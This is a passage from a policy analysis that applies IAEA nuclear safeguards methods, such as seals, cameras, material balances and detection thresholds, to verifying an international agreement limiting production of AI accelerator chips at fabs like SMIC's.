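The IAEA's conclusions about China therefore do not cover the facilities China did not offer. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, for 2024, the agency found that material in the selected facilities in all five nuclear-weapon states had either remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn by the states as their agreements allow. A chip agreement on the same terms would let China offer an older fab for inspection and leave SMIC's most advanced ones off the list, or withdraw wafers from the accounts after inspectors had counted them.

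China's current position leaves some room for a stricter agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that transparency about nuclear weapons should be voluntary, and it opposes a universal template for verifying disarmament. But it supports verification tied to specific treaties if that verification is balanced and does not discriminate. China has agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory for the nuclear test-ban treaty, and had built all but one of the stations by April 2026.

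These stations monitor for nuclear explosions and do not expose the inside of a Chinese factory. The enrichment plant is a closer precedent, since China accepted foreign inspectors at a sensitive industrial site. But China chose that plant itself, and a limit on AI chips would require access to the fabs it has most reason to protect. China would be more likely to consider letting American inspectors into SMIC if Chinese inspectors got equivalent access to advanced fabs in the United States.

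## Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors use seals, cameras and automatic sensors to monitor material between visits. Inspectors who visit a fab 12 times a year could use much of the same equipment, but mainly where wafers sit still or pass through a few known doors.

### What a seal proves

A seal is a tag or small device that inspectors fasten to a closed lid, door or valve so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. It does not prevent access, because an operator who does not mind being found out can cut it off.

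Someone can cut through the back of a crate and leave its seal intact, so inspectors have to check the container, the fastening (often a wire or cable through the lid) and the seal itself. Security researchers have published doubts about how reliably seals in general reveal tampering, so inspectors often back them up with a second measure.

A seal also preserves only what inspectors knew when they attached it. If they read the marks on 25 finished wafers, checked the design and sealed the carrier, they can still treat those wafers as verified six months later. If they sealed the carrier without looking inside, they know only that nobody has opened it since.

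One of the IAEA's two main kinds of seal is passive, meaning it has no power supply. The traditional version is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire, and inspectors have to send it back to headquarters for examination. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a newer passive seal that inspectors can check on the spot is gradually replacing it.

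Active seals contain electronics, and a common type sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time whenever the loop opens or closes. The IAEA has begun to replace its older electronic seal with a new model, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. For a fab, the time record would be the main advantage. A broken passive seal on a crate of wafers would show that someone had opened the crate since the last visit, but an active seal would also show when, and inspectors could compare that time with the fab's logs.

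### Cameras and unattended monitors

The IAEA's surveillance cameras record what happens around nuclear material while inspectors are away. Inspectors later review the pictures for movements that the operator did not declare. In 2023, the IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras and verified 26,000 seals.

Reviewing the pictures takes a lot of time, so the agency has authorised image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

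Unattended monitors take measurements without an inspector present. A recent one, which the United States supplied, determines the enrichment of uranium in cylinders at centrifuge plants and the mass of uranium-235 inside. Some equipment also sends its data to IAEA offices, so inspectors do not have to collect it and can see early when a device is failing. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities this way, about 12% of the 1,367 facilities and other locations on its list.

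Remote equipment is especially useful when inspectors cannot travel. The IAEA says this equipment has helped maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted physical access to some facilities.

The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% across digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended systems in the year to June 2025. It bases this figure on the number of failures divided by the number of times the systems were in use, and attributes the result to preventive maintenance and backup components. Where one failure would be especially serious, inspectors can use two independent systems together. The IAEA recently approved this arrangement for a spent fuel store in Brazil.

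### Why sealing the production line fails

Wafers on the production line travel in closed carriers, but a carrier has to open at nearly every machine, which would break any seal on it. If each of the example fab's 1,200 carriers opens 500 times during its three months on the line, that is about 6,700 openings a day. If the carriers were resealed each time, the fab would break as many seals in four days as the IAEA verifies in a year.

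Active seals could record all these openings without having to be replaced, but the records would have little value because each opening would be a normal part of production. The records would not show whether 25 wafers went into the machine and only 24 came back.

Seals are much more useful on things that should stay shut. The table lists a suggested measure for each part of the example fab, with invented figures for how often each part opens.

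| What inspectors want to protect | How often it opens or moves | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers on the production line | About 6,700 openings a day | Counters on machines, checked against the wafer list |
| Store of finished wafers | 12 or 13 carriers in and out each day | Cameras or a laser curtain, with seals on long-term stock |
| Stock of dies held for later packaging | A few times a month | Seals |
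| Shipments to the packaging plant | One container a day | An active seal on each container |
| Scrap awaiting destruction | One carrier in each day, emptied monthly | Seals and a camera |
| Idle machines | Never, while idle | Seals |
| Masks for designs not in production | Rarely | Seals on the cabinet |
| Emergency exits | Almost never | Seals |

Seals do not prevent access, which is useful on, for example, emergency exits. Locking a fire door would be dangerous, but people can still escape through a sealed one, and the broken seal shows afterwards that someone opened it.

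A laser curtain detects anything that enters a defined area. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states as an alternative to sealing every cask of spent fuel separately. One curtain in front of a rack of finished wafers could replace dozens of seals. Since the fab would use the rack every day, inspectors would have to match each interruption of the beam with a declared delivery or withdrawal.

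The number of seals needed for shipments depends on what inspectors choose to seal. The example fab sends about 372 carriers a month to packaging. Sealing each one would take nearly 4,500 seals a year, almost a fifth of the number the IAEA verifies worldwide. If the fab packed each day's carriers into one container, it would need only 365 seals a year. But each container would hold about 14,000 good dies, so a broken seal would put many more dies in doubt. The packaging plant would have to leave that container closed until someone could read every wafer mark inside.

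### Watching the exits

Carriers cross the boundary of the production line far less often than they are opened inside it. In a month, about 400 carriers of blanks enter the line, 372 carriers of finished wafers leave for electrical test, and 28 carriers of scrap go to the store. That makes 800 crossings, or about 27 a day. A camera and a mark reader at each crossing point could record them all, and fabs would probably object less to a camera facing a door than to one facing their machines.

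The IAEA's reliability figure is a rough guide to how often such a system might fail. If the equipment missed 0.1% of crossings, it would miss one carrier about every five weeks. A second, independent reader would make a missed carrier very unlikely, unless something such as a power cut disabled both readers.

People and their belongings are harder to check than carriers. Portal monitors at nuclear sites can detect radiation through a bag or a coat, but silicon emits none, so guards or scanners would have to look for the object itself. A whole 300 mm wafer is wide and rigid, so it would be hard to hide from an ordinary bag scanner or a search. Staff also have to change their clothes when they leave a cleanroom, so the changing area is a natural place for a checkpoint.

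Portals would be much less effective at the packaging plant because loose dies are much easier to hide, and finding one on a person would require searches that few employees would tolerate. Since losing a few dies matters less than losing a carrier, the plant could concentrate on vehicles and freight, and rely on its count of good and failed dies to reveal repeated small thefts.

### Counters on machines

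Inspectors need another method for the production line, such as the instruments Baker suggested putting on machines. The simplest might be a sensor at the port where a lithography machine receives its wafers, which would read each wafer's number and record the time.

Lithography is a good place for the sensors because every wafer has to go through it repeatedly and there are few machines. If each wafer needs 60 exposures and each machine can make 60,000 exposures a month, the example fab needs about ten machines. An undeclared wafer would pass the sensors 60 times, and each time its number would be missing from the fab's list.

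The sensors could also help distinguish rework from secret production. A wafer in the example fab is exposed every day and a half on average, but one that needs a layer reprinted usually comes back sooner. If the fab reported 12,000 repeat exposures, inspectors could check whether the same wafers had returned early. If an operator gave 200 undeclared wafers numbers copied from declared ones, the sensors would record those numbers too often, and sometimes in two places at nearly the same time.

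These measures depend on whether inspectors can trust the data. A sensor can digitally sign each record so that inspectors can detect any later change, but the signature does not show that the sensor was reading real wafers. As with a seal, inspectors would have to check the whole installation, including the housing, the cable and the sensor's position. The sensor should sit outside the machine, because maintenance engineers have to open the machine regularly.

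The fab would also have to trust the sensor, since a foreign device beside its most valuable machines might collect more than wafer numbers. The inspectorate could bring 20 identical sensors and let the fab choose ten at random to take apart. If five contained hidden parts, the chance that the fab would pick none of them is 1.6%. The fab would then install the other ten, and inspectors would seal the housings.

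The IAEA already shares some equipment with national and regional authorities, which have supplied cameras and other hardware for joint use and helped develop software for reviewing the data. Joint use would save money at a fab, but inspectors would still need their own signed copy of the data, particularly if the fab and the national authority answered to the same government.

### Checking before an irreversible step

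Most inspection methods reveal a problem after it has happened. For a few steps that would be too late, so the IAEA has developed software to verify them almost as they occur.

The main reason for this work is a site in Finland where the operator will put spent reactor fuel into copper canisters, weld them shut and bury them about 450 metres underground. After that, nobody will want to dig up a canister to check its contents. Plenteda (2014), in *Study on the Near Real Time (NRT) impact of Safeguards measures*, described the aim as verifying the declared fuel before encapsulation.

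*Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari and colleagues, 2024) describes software that combines readings from unattended instruments, which track the fuel through each stage, into events such as the arrival of a fuel assembly. The software compares these events with the activities the operator has declared. If they match, it notifies the operator, the state authority and both inspectorates, the IAEA and Euratom, before the operator takes the next irreversible step. Inspectors have to act only at key decision points. Murtezi, of the European Commission's energy department, describes several layers of different sensors along the route, so the system would not depend on any one instrument.

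An earlier version is in use at Chornobyl in Ukraine, at a plant that puts spent fuel into canisters for long-term storage. Alessandrello, Bertl and Mingrone's *A Near Real Time System (NRTS) To Semi-automatically Verify The Activities* reports that the software sends its notice in under two hours. During a test in which the plant filled and welded a canister of real fuel, the software verified the activities automatically with an efficiency of almost 97%. The IAEA is also developing a version for two facilities in Japan.

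In a fab, the equivalent of welding a canister is sawing a wafer, because the wafer's mark no longer identifies the dies afterwards. A matching system at the saw could work like this:

1. The fab declares which wafers it will cut that day and sends the test map for each one.
2. A reader at the saw records the number of each wafer that arrives, and a camera compares its pattern with the declared design.
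3. The software checks that the wafer is on the day's list, that it has passed through electrical test, and that no wafer with the same number has already been cut or scrapped.
4. If everything matches, the fab receives permission to cut. If not, the wafer goes into a sealed cabinet until an inspector can look at it.
5. After the good dies have gone to packaging, a camera photographs the film that held the wafer. The software compares the gaps with the test map.

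The example fab cuts about 310 wafers a day, so a two-hour wait would hold up about 26 at a time, roughly one carrier. Customers would hardly notice, since packaging takes weeks. If the software could match 97% of wafers automatically, people would have to examine about nine a day. The 97% rate comes from a test with a single fuel canister, though, and could be higher or lower for wafers.

The software can only match events that the sensors detect. If the fab had a second saw in an undeclared room, a wafer cut there would never reach the reader. The system would need a time limit to catch this. It would raise an alarm if, say, ten days after testing, a wafer had not reached the declared saw and was not in a verified store.

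### When continuity is lost

Sooner or later a seal will break or a camera will fail, and inspectors will have to find out how much they still know. This is considerably easier with nuclear material because they can measure it again. If someone cuts the seal on a drum of plutonium, inspectors can weigh the drum and measure the radiation from its contents. If the results match the earlier ones, they can attach a new seal. If some of the plutonium is missing, the new measurements will show the loss, but not when it occurred.

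Wafers allow only part of this recovery. Inspectors can recount the wafers still in the building, read their marks, compare their patterns with the design and retest finished dies. But a wafer that has left emits no radiation for a detector to find, and inspectors may have only a good copy of its record.

A fab's contents also change quickly. Suppose all monitoring at the example fab stops for a month, just after inspectors have verified the 30,000 wafers on the line. When the inspectors return, they can expect to find and re-identify about 20,000 of those wafers. The other 10,000 will have left as finished wafers or scrap. Inspectors will be able to count the 10,000 new wafers started in the meantime, but they will not know whether others started and disappeared.

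Inspectors would be least certain about the 9,300 wafers that the fab says it finished. Many of their dies would already be in packages. If inspectors could not examine the failed dies, they would have to rely on the fab's own test results. After three months without monitoring, almost none of the wafers they had originally verified would still be on the line.

### Iran since 2022

The IAEA's continuity of knowledge in Iran weakened before the agency lost it. According to Crisis Group, Director General Rafael Grossi warned the agency's board that Iran was not answering requests for access to monitoring equipment. He said the agency's confidence that it could maintain continuity had been falling for some time and had recently fallen much further.

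Ordinary inspections of declared nuclear material continued after Iran removed the extra monitoring equipment in June 2022. Inspectors could therefore still measure Iran's enriched uranium, even though they had permanently lost track of its production of centrifuge parts.

Inspections of the uranium stopped when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. On 28 June, according to Georgia Tech, Iran announced that it had ended its cooperation with the IAEA. By 19 November, the IAEA (2025) reported, Iran was again allowing inspections, with advance notice, at almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. But the agency had not done any verification at the attacked sites, and it was still waiting for the report Iran owed it on those sites and the material in them.

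The partial recovery did not last. In a letter dated 2 February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency wrote that month that it could give no information about the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. A second war began on 28 February, and the agency then stopped all verification under Iran's safeguards agreement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group. In June, an IAEA board resolution (2026) noted that the agency had been unable to draw a conclusion about Iran in its safeguards report for 2025.

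Grossi asked again for immediate access at a UN Security Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied to such criticism in November. He argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

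Better equipment would not have prevented this. The IAEA's devices worked more than 99.9% of the time in the year it lost track of Iran's uranium. In Ukraine, remote monitoring could substitute for absent inspectors because the government wanted the monitoring to continue.

If inspectors get back in and find the uranium cylinders, they can measure the contents and compare the total with the 440 kg of June 2025. A similar gap at a fab would be much harder to repair. In the 17 months from June 2025 to November 2026, the example fab would have finished about 158,000 wafers with 7.1 million good dies, and returning inspectors would find completely different wafers on the line.

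In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, AI policy researcher Brundage points out that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet the war happened anyway. An equivalent body for AI might therefore be necessary but not sufficient. Brundage also thinks chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines. This is a good reason for optimism about chips that depend on those two companies, but a weaker one for SMIC, which makes its own wafers and may in time get its machines from Chinese suppliers.

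An agreement on chips could at least settle in advance how to account for a gap, regardless of who caused it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop AI chip production at any facility that inspectors could not track. If production continued anyway, inspectors could assume that the fab had run at full capacity with its best verified yield, and count the resulting dies against its limit. For the example fab, a three-month gap would use up about 1.26 million of an annual limit of 5 million dies. A state whose fab had stood idle would object, and would need independent evidence, such as seals on the machines still intact when inspectors returned.

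## How many missing chips would matter, and how soon

Negotiators have to decide how many missing chips would justify a dispute. Nuclear inspectors base their threshold on the amount of material needed to make a bomb. For chips, the threshold would have to be based on an amount of computing that the parties had agreed to forbid.

### The IAEA's quantity and time goals

The IAEA plans inspections at a plant around two goals. The quantity goal is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb, over an accounting period. The time goal is to detect the sudden removal of that amount before the state could use it. How quickly inspectors must act depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The last column gives the detection goals that *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards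 for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes from an earlier IAEA glossary.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds, unused mixed fuel, scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

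In its conversion times, the IAEA assumes that a state has already built the plants, tested the processes with substitute materials and finished every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Cochran thinks the conversion time for metal is realistic because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

The detection goals are less strict than the conversion times imply. An advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran finds it puzzling that the goal for metal is a month when conversion takes 7–10 days, and adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon. His organisation had earlier proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The IAEA has kept its values, and those for uranium date from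 its first glossary in 1980, according to an article that Moore quotes.

### Working back from a hidden cluster

Suppose an agreement aims to prevent any state from secretly assembling a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with two logic dies. The example fab gets 45 good dies from each finished wafer and finishes 111,600 wafers a year, so:

good dies = 100,000 × 2 = 200,000

wafers = 200,000 / 45 = 4,444

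share of yearly output = 4,444 / 111,600 = 4%

If a fifth of the accelerators failed in packaging, the state would need 250,000 dies, or 5% of the fab's output. The IAEA allows for similar losses in its nuclear thresholds, but a chip threshold would be safer without the allowance, because packaging yields can improve quickly.

One significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, or 0.1% of the 8,000 kg a year at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. The fab's inspectors would be looking for a loss of 4% of annual output, a share 40 times as large. To detect a loss that size with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, they could accept a standard deviation of about 61,000 dies in the annual balance, or 1.2% of output. The equivalent limit for Rokkasho is 0.03% of its annual plutonium.

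An error of 1.2% is still small compared with the uncertainty in a fab's yield. At a true yield of 50%, it corresponds to only 0.6 percentage points. If the fab understated its yield by five points, as in the earlier example, it would have enough dies for the cluster in just under five months. If it understated its yield by one point, it would need two years. Material accounting is therefore easier at a fab than at Rokkasho only if inspectors count the failed dies or measure the yield themselves.

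### Which cluster to forbid

The choice of a 100,000-accelerator cluster is arbitrary. That many chips would be about 7% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and a fifth of the 500,000 accelerators that, according to Tom's Hardware, Cambricon hoped to deliver that year.

The computing power of missing chips depends on their type. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950 at about half an Nvidia H100, so 100,000 of them would equal about 50,000 H100s. That is about three-fifths of the computing power at one of Huawei's sites in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents. It is about 3% of the computing power at the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Matching Colossus 2 would take 3 million Ascend 950s, which contain 6 million dies, more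 than the example fab makes in a year.

A much smaller cluster can still be useful. The Chinese technology company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

Another way to choose the cluster is to start from a limit on training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, four of which limit total training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). The next table shows how many dies a state would have to hide to reach each level in 100 days. It assumes that an Ascend 950 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision and that the cluster achieves 40% of this. The 40% may be generous, given Huawei's immature software.

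| Training run | Ascend 950s | Good dies | Example fab's wafers | Share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 580 | 13 | 0.01% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 5,800 | 130 | 0.1% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 58,000 | 1,300 | 1.2% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 580,000 | 12,900 | 12% |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the fab's inspectors would have to detect the loss of about the same share of output as inspectors at Rokkasho, and at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of that share. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the lowest of these limits and also requires owners to report any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s are equivalent to 32 Ascend 950s, whose dies the example fab could make from two wafers. The 20 wafers missing from the earlier monthly balance would supply about 14 such clusters, but less than half a percent of the 100,000-accelerator cluster.

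Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking works for clusters of any size, because inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to a monitored site. This is a fair description of numbered wafers and finished accelerators, but it is less convincing for the dies in between, because inspectors may have to infer the number of good dies from the yield. With a standard deviation of 1.2%, inspectors could use the accounts to reliably detect a theft large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not one only large enough for 10²⁶ FLOP.

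### A choice on a continuous scale

The first nuclear weapon changes a state's position in a way that the 100,000th accelerator does not. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) uses this contrast to argue against the whole nuclear model. Even an old, crude bomb has enormous strategic value, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. The article acknowledges that superintelligence might create a similar divide, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

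Computing power grows gradually with the number of chips, so no particular number is a natural boundary. That is not a strong reason to give up on accounting, because governments often set limits on things without natural boundaries. The gradual scale even helps inspectors in one way, since missing 10% of a hidden cluster gives the state roughly 10% of the cluster's computing power, while missing a diversion of 8 kg of plutonium may give it a bomb. An agreement could therefore match penalties to the size of the shortfall, instead of treating any shortfall below a threshold as harmless and any above it as a crisis.

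A threshold in computing power would make more sense than one in chips. A limit of 100,000 accelerators would allow 50,000 H100-equivalents if they were Ascend 950s, but about 390,000 if they matched the average for Nvidia's 2026 output, which is about 3.9 H100-equivalents per accelerator on Epoch AI's figures. A limit on chips would also encourage companies to build fewer, larger ones. Huawei plans to double the performance of each accelerator in each of the next two generations, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would have four times the current performance. Epoch AI expects SMIC's newer process to fit only about 20% more transistors per unit of area, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A cluster with a given computing power would then need three-quarters fewer accelerators, but the number of wafers needed would fall by much less.

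Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Inspectors at a fab could apply the same method to each declared design. An Ascend 950 die would count as a quarter of an H100, so an example wafer with 45 good dies would count as about 11 H100s.

This measure leaves out memory, networking and software. The two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same logic die, but one has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the other. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and 3.2% in memory bandwidth. An agreement might also need to limit memory bandwidth, particularly if the parties were worried about running models as well as training them.

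### Why the threshold would keep moving

Plutonium's properties don't change from year to year, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the computing required for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls about threefold a year in the middle of that range.

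If the original 200,000 dies provided a dangerous capability in the first year, about 67,000 would be enough a year later, 22,000 after two years and 7,400 after three. The last figure is 0.15% of the example fab's yearly output, close to the share that accountants at large plutonium plants have been unable to track. Sampling would also take more work, because inspectors need about three times as many checks when there are a third as many false wafers to find.

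Barnett (2025) suggests that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The paper estimated how much computing power went into finding 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The threshold could also rise, depending on what the parties want to prevent. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the agreement were meant to stop one state from secretly overtaking another, the relevant cluster would grow with the declared ones. It would instead shrink as algorithms improved if the aim were to keep everyone below a dangerous capability. Negotiators would have to choose between these aims at the start, because they lead to very different accounts within two or three years.

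Scher and colleagues propose that a technical body reassess definitions and change them as needed. A yearly review seems the minimum if the threshold could fall by two-thirds in a year. A state might resist a revision that subjected its fabs to many more inspections, just as IAEA members have reason to resist a lower significant quantity. To address this, states could agree in advance on a schedule of reductions that take effect automatically unless a vote stops them.

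### From diverted wafer to working cluster

The chip equivalent of conversion time is how long a state would take to turn diverted wafers or dies into a working cluster. Epoch AI estimates that a finished wafer spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final testing. The table adds an assumed one to two months to install and connect the accelerators.

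Production time varies more. The example fab takes three months, but China's fabs may be much slower. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months from wafer start to packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

| What the state diverts | Time to a working cluster | Longest interval between checks |
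|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | 1–2 months | None: continuous monitoring |
| Good dies | 3–4 months | 1 month |
| Finished wafers | 3–5 months | 1 month |
| Blank wafers, example fab | 6–8 months | 4 months |
| Blank wafers, SMIC | 9–10 months | 7 months |

The last column answers Cochran's complaint about diplomacy by reserving two months for a response, one for inspectors to investigate and one for governments to act:

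longest interval = shortest time to a working cluster − time to respond

These times assume that the state already has memory, packaging machines and a building with power. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer of high-bandwidth memory and finishing the accelerator that uses it. It also estimates that China will make enough of this memory for only about 240,000 accelerators in 2026, so secretly equipping 100,000 would take over 40% of the supply. But a state could avoid this bottleneck by using slower, more widely available memory, as one version of the Ascend 950 appears to do.

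A new building would usually take longer to finish than the chips. Epoch AI gives about two years for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, although Quartz (2026) reported that the target for Colossus 2 was 12 months. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that in the United States the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months and the average wait for power is four years. The hidden cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents would need far less than a gigawatt, about 105 megawatts at the Inner Mongolia site's ratio of power to computing. A state could prepare the sites before it took any wafers, so inspectors should not count on construction delays, just as the IAEA does not assume that a state still has to build its bomb factory.

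Even with everything prepared, a wafer is closer to spent fuel than to plutonium metal, because it still needs months of work before it can be used. Inspectors concerned only about training would have some additional time. On the same assumptions as before, a cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950s would take about a month to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and more than nine months for 10²⁷. However, the cluster could start running an existing model on its first day.

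### How often to close the balance

Inspectors should close the accounts for finished wafers and dies every month. They should do the same for the production line, because some of its wafers are always within days of completion. For blank wafers in the store, closing the accounts three or four times a year would be enough.

For a monthly balance, inspectors could check a random sample of the 30,000 wafers on the line and read every mark only once a year. The IAEA uses interim inspections to look for abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and the material balance to look for protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up over the accounting period. In the example fab, a random check of 16 wafers would have a 90% chance of revealing that 4,444 of the 30,000 were missing or fake. Inspectors would still have to verify the wafers that the fab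 recorded as finished or scrapped, since an operator would be unlikely to leave 4,444 missing wafers on the list of those still on the line.

Abrupt diversion would be a poor strategy for the fab anyway, because 200,000 good dies are almost half of its monthly output.

### Small diversions that add up

A patient operator could combine several methods. Suppose that each month the example fab understates its yield by one percentage point (8,370 good dies), turns 60 test wafers into products (2,700) and loses another 20 wafers in the material balance (900). None of these would look like a serious threat by itself, but together they would supply about 12,000 good dies a month, enough for the cluster in about 17 months. Inspectors should therefore convert every unexplained loss into good dies and keep a running total.

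Inspectors should also add up losses across fabs. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure equals six example fabs, which could supply the hidden cluster if each diverted 0.7% of its good dies. To detect this at the same standard, inspectors would need to keep the standard deviation of the error at each fab to about 0.5% if the errors were independent. If all six fabs used the same flawed test program, the errors would add up instead of partly cancelling, and the standard deviation would have to be 0.2%.

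A state could also split the dies among several small sites and train one model across them. These sites will become harder to find because chips deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. The owner of the 105-megawatt cluster would need at least 11 sites to keep each one below that level. The threshold should therefore apply to a state's total hidden computing power rather than the size of its largest hidden building.

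Small diversions can add up, as they have with accelerators smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate of their total computing power at the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 13 times that of the hidden cluster.

The running total should cover several years, because hidden dies still exist after an accounting period ends. A long running total matters more if the threshold is falling. Suppose a fab hides 50,000 dies in the first year, a quarter of the threshold. If the threshold then falls threefold a year, the same dies will exceed it after about 15 months, even if the fab never hides another. Old accelerators lose importance relative to new ones, as the earlier figures for Huawei and Nvidia showed, but they can still become more dangerous in absolute terms. Whenever the parties lowered the threshold, inspectors would have to recheck discrepancies they had previously accepted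 as too small to matter.

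## Wafers are neither scarce nor weapons-usable: what to account for instead

A hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 4,444 of the example fab's wafers. But wafers are an odd thing to count because, unlike plutonium, blank silicon wafers are not rare, can't be used in a bomb and aren't easy for instruments to detect. Some of these differences only affect where the accounts should begin, while others are reasons to count machines and masks as well.

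### Cheap silicon and plentiful uranium

Suppliers shipped 3,756 million square inches of silicon wafers in the third quarter of 2026, 13.4% more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). A 300 mm wafer is about 110 square inches, so this area equals about 34 million such wafers, or over 11 million a month. The example fab would use about one in every 1,100 of them.

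Blank wafers are also cheap. SEMI put the industry's 2025 revenue at $11.4 billion for 12,973 million square inches, or about $96 for the area of a 300 mm wafer. TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* (2026) gives a higher revenue total of $13.4 billion, or about $113 for the same area. Both averages cover all sizes and grades, and the best wafers for advanced logic cost more. Even so, enough blanks for the hidden cluster would cost around half a million dollars.

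Wafer supply is getting tighter. Chen (2026), in *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply*, reported that the memory maker Micron had signed a ten-year supply agreement with GlobalWafers and given it $500 million in support. Prices of polished 300 mm wafers could rise by more than 40% in 2027, according to TweakTown's *12-inch polished Silicon Wafer Prices could rise over 40% in 2027* (2026), but a government could easily pay 40% more for 4,444 wafers.

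China also has its own wafer suppliers. Xi'an Eswin could make over 850,000 300 mm wafers a month by the end of 2025 and expected to reach about 1.2 million a month by the end of 2026, according to 张's *AI算力狂飙催生百亿需求，半导体硅片涨价拐点确认*. SMIC's projected advanced capacity for 2026, 60,000 wafers a month, would use only 7% of Eswin's 2025 capacity. Domestic supply weakens one of the better checks on a fab's accounts, because foreign suppliers have no record of wafers that SMIC buys in China.

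But nuclear accounting doesn't depend on scarcity either. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* puts the world's identified recoverable uranium at about 7.9 million tonnes at the start of 2023. The IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so nearly 800,000 significant quantities are in the ground.

The IAEA deals with this by leaving most uranium out of the full accounts until it is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment and leaves the process stage that produced it. Before full safeguards begin at that point, states only have to report certain exports and imports, and states with an additional protocol also report on their mines.

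The starting point for full accounting has moved as the nuclear industry has changed. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, it was originally the output of conversion plants, which prepare uranium for enrichment. In 2003 the IAEA moved it to an earlier purified form of uranium. Full accounting at Canada's Blind River refinery then began when workers added drums of yellowcake, or concentrated ore, to the production line, and excluded the tens of thousands of drums in storage there. By 2015 the IAEA was considering moving the starting point again, partly because some suppliers were advertising yellowcake pure enough to make fuel without further processing.

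For chips, full accounting could begin when a blank wafer enters a site that can print advanced logic. SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month are about half a percent of world shipments, so inspectors could ignore nearly all the world's wafers. Suppliers would have to report only the wafers they sell to these sites. The accounting boundary should include each site's wafer store, or blank wafers could pile up just outside it, as the drums did at Blind River.

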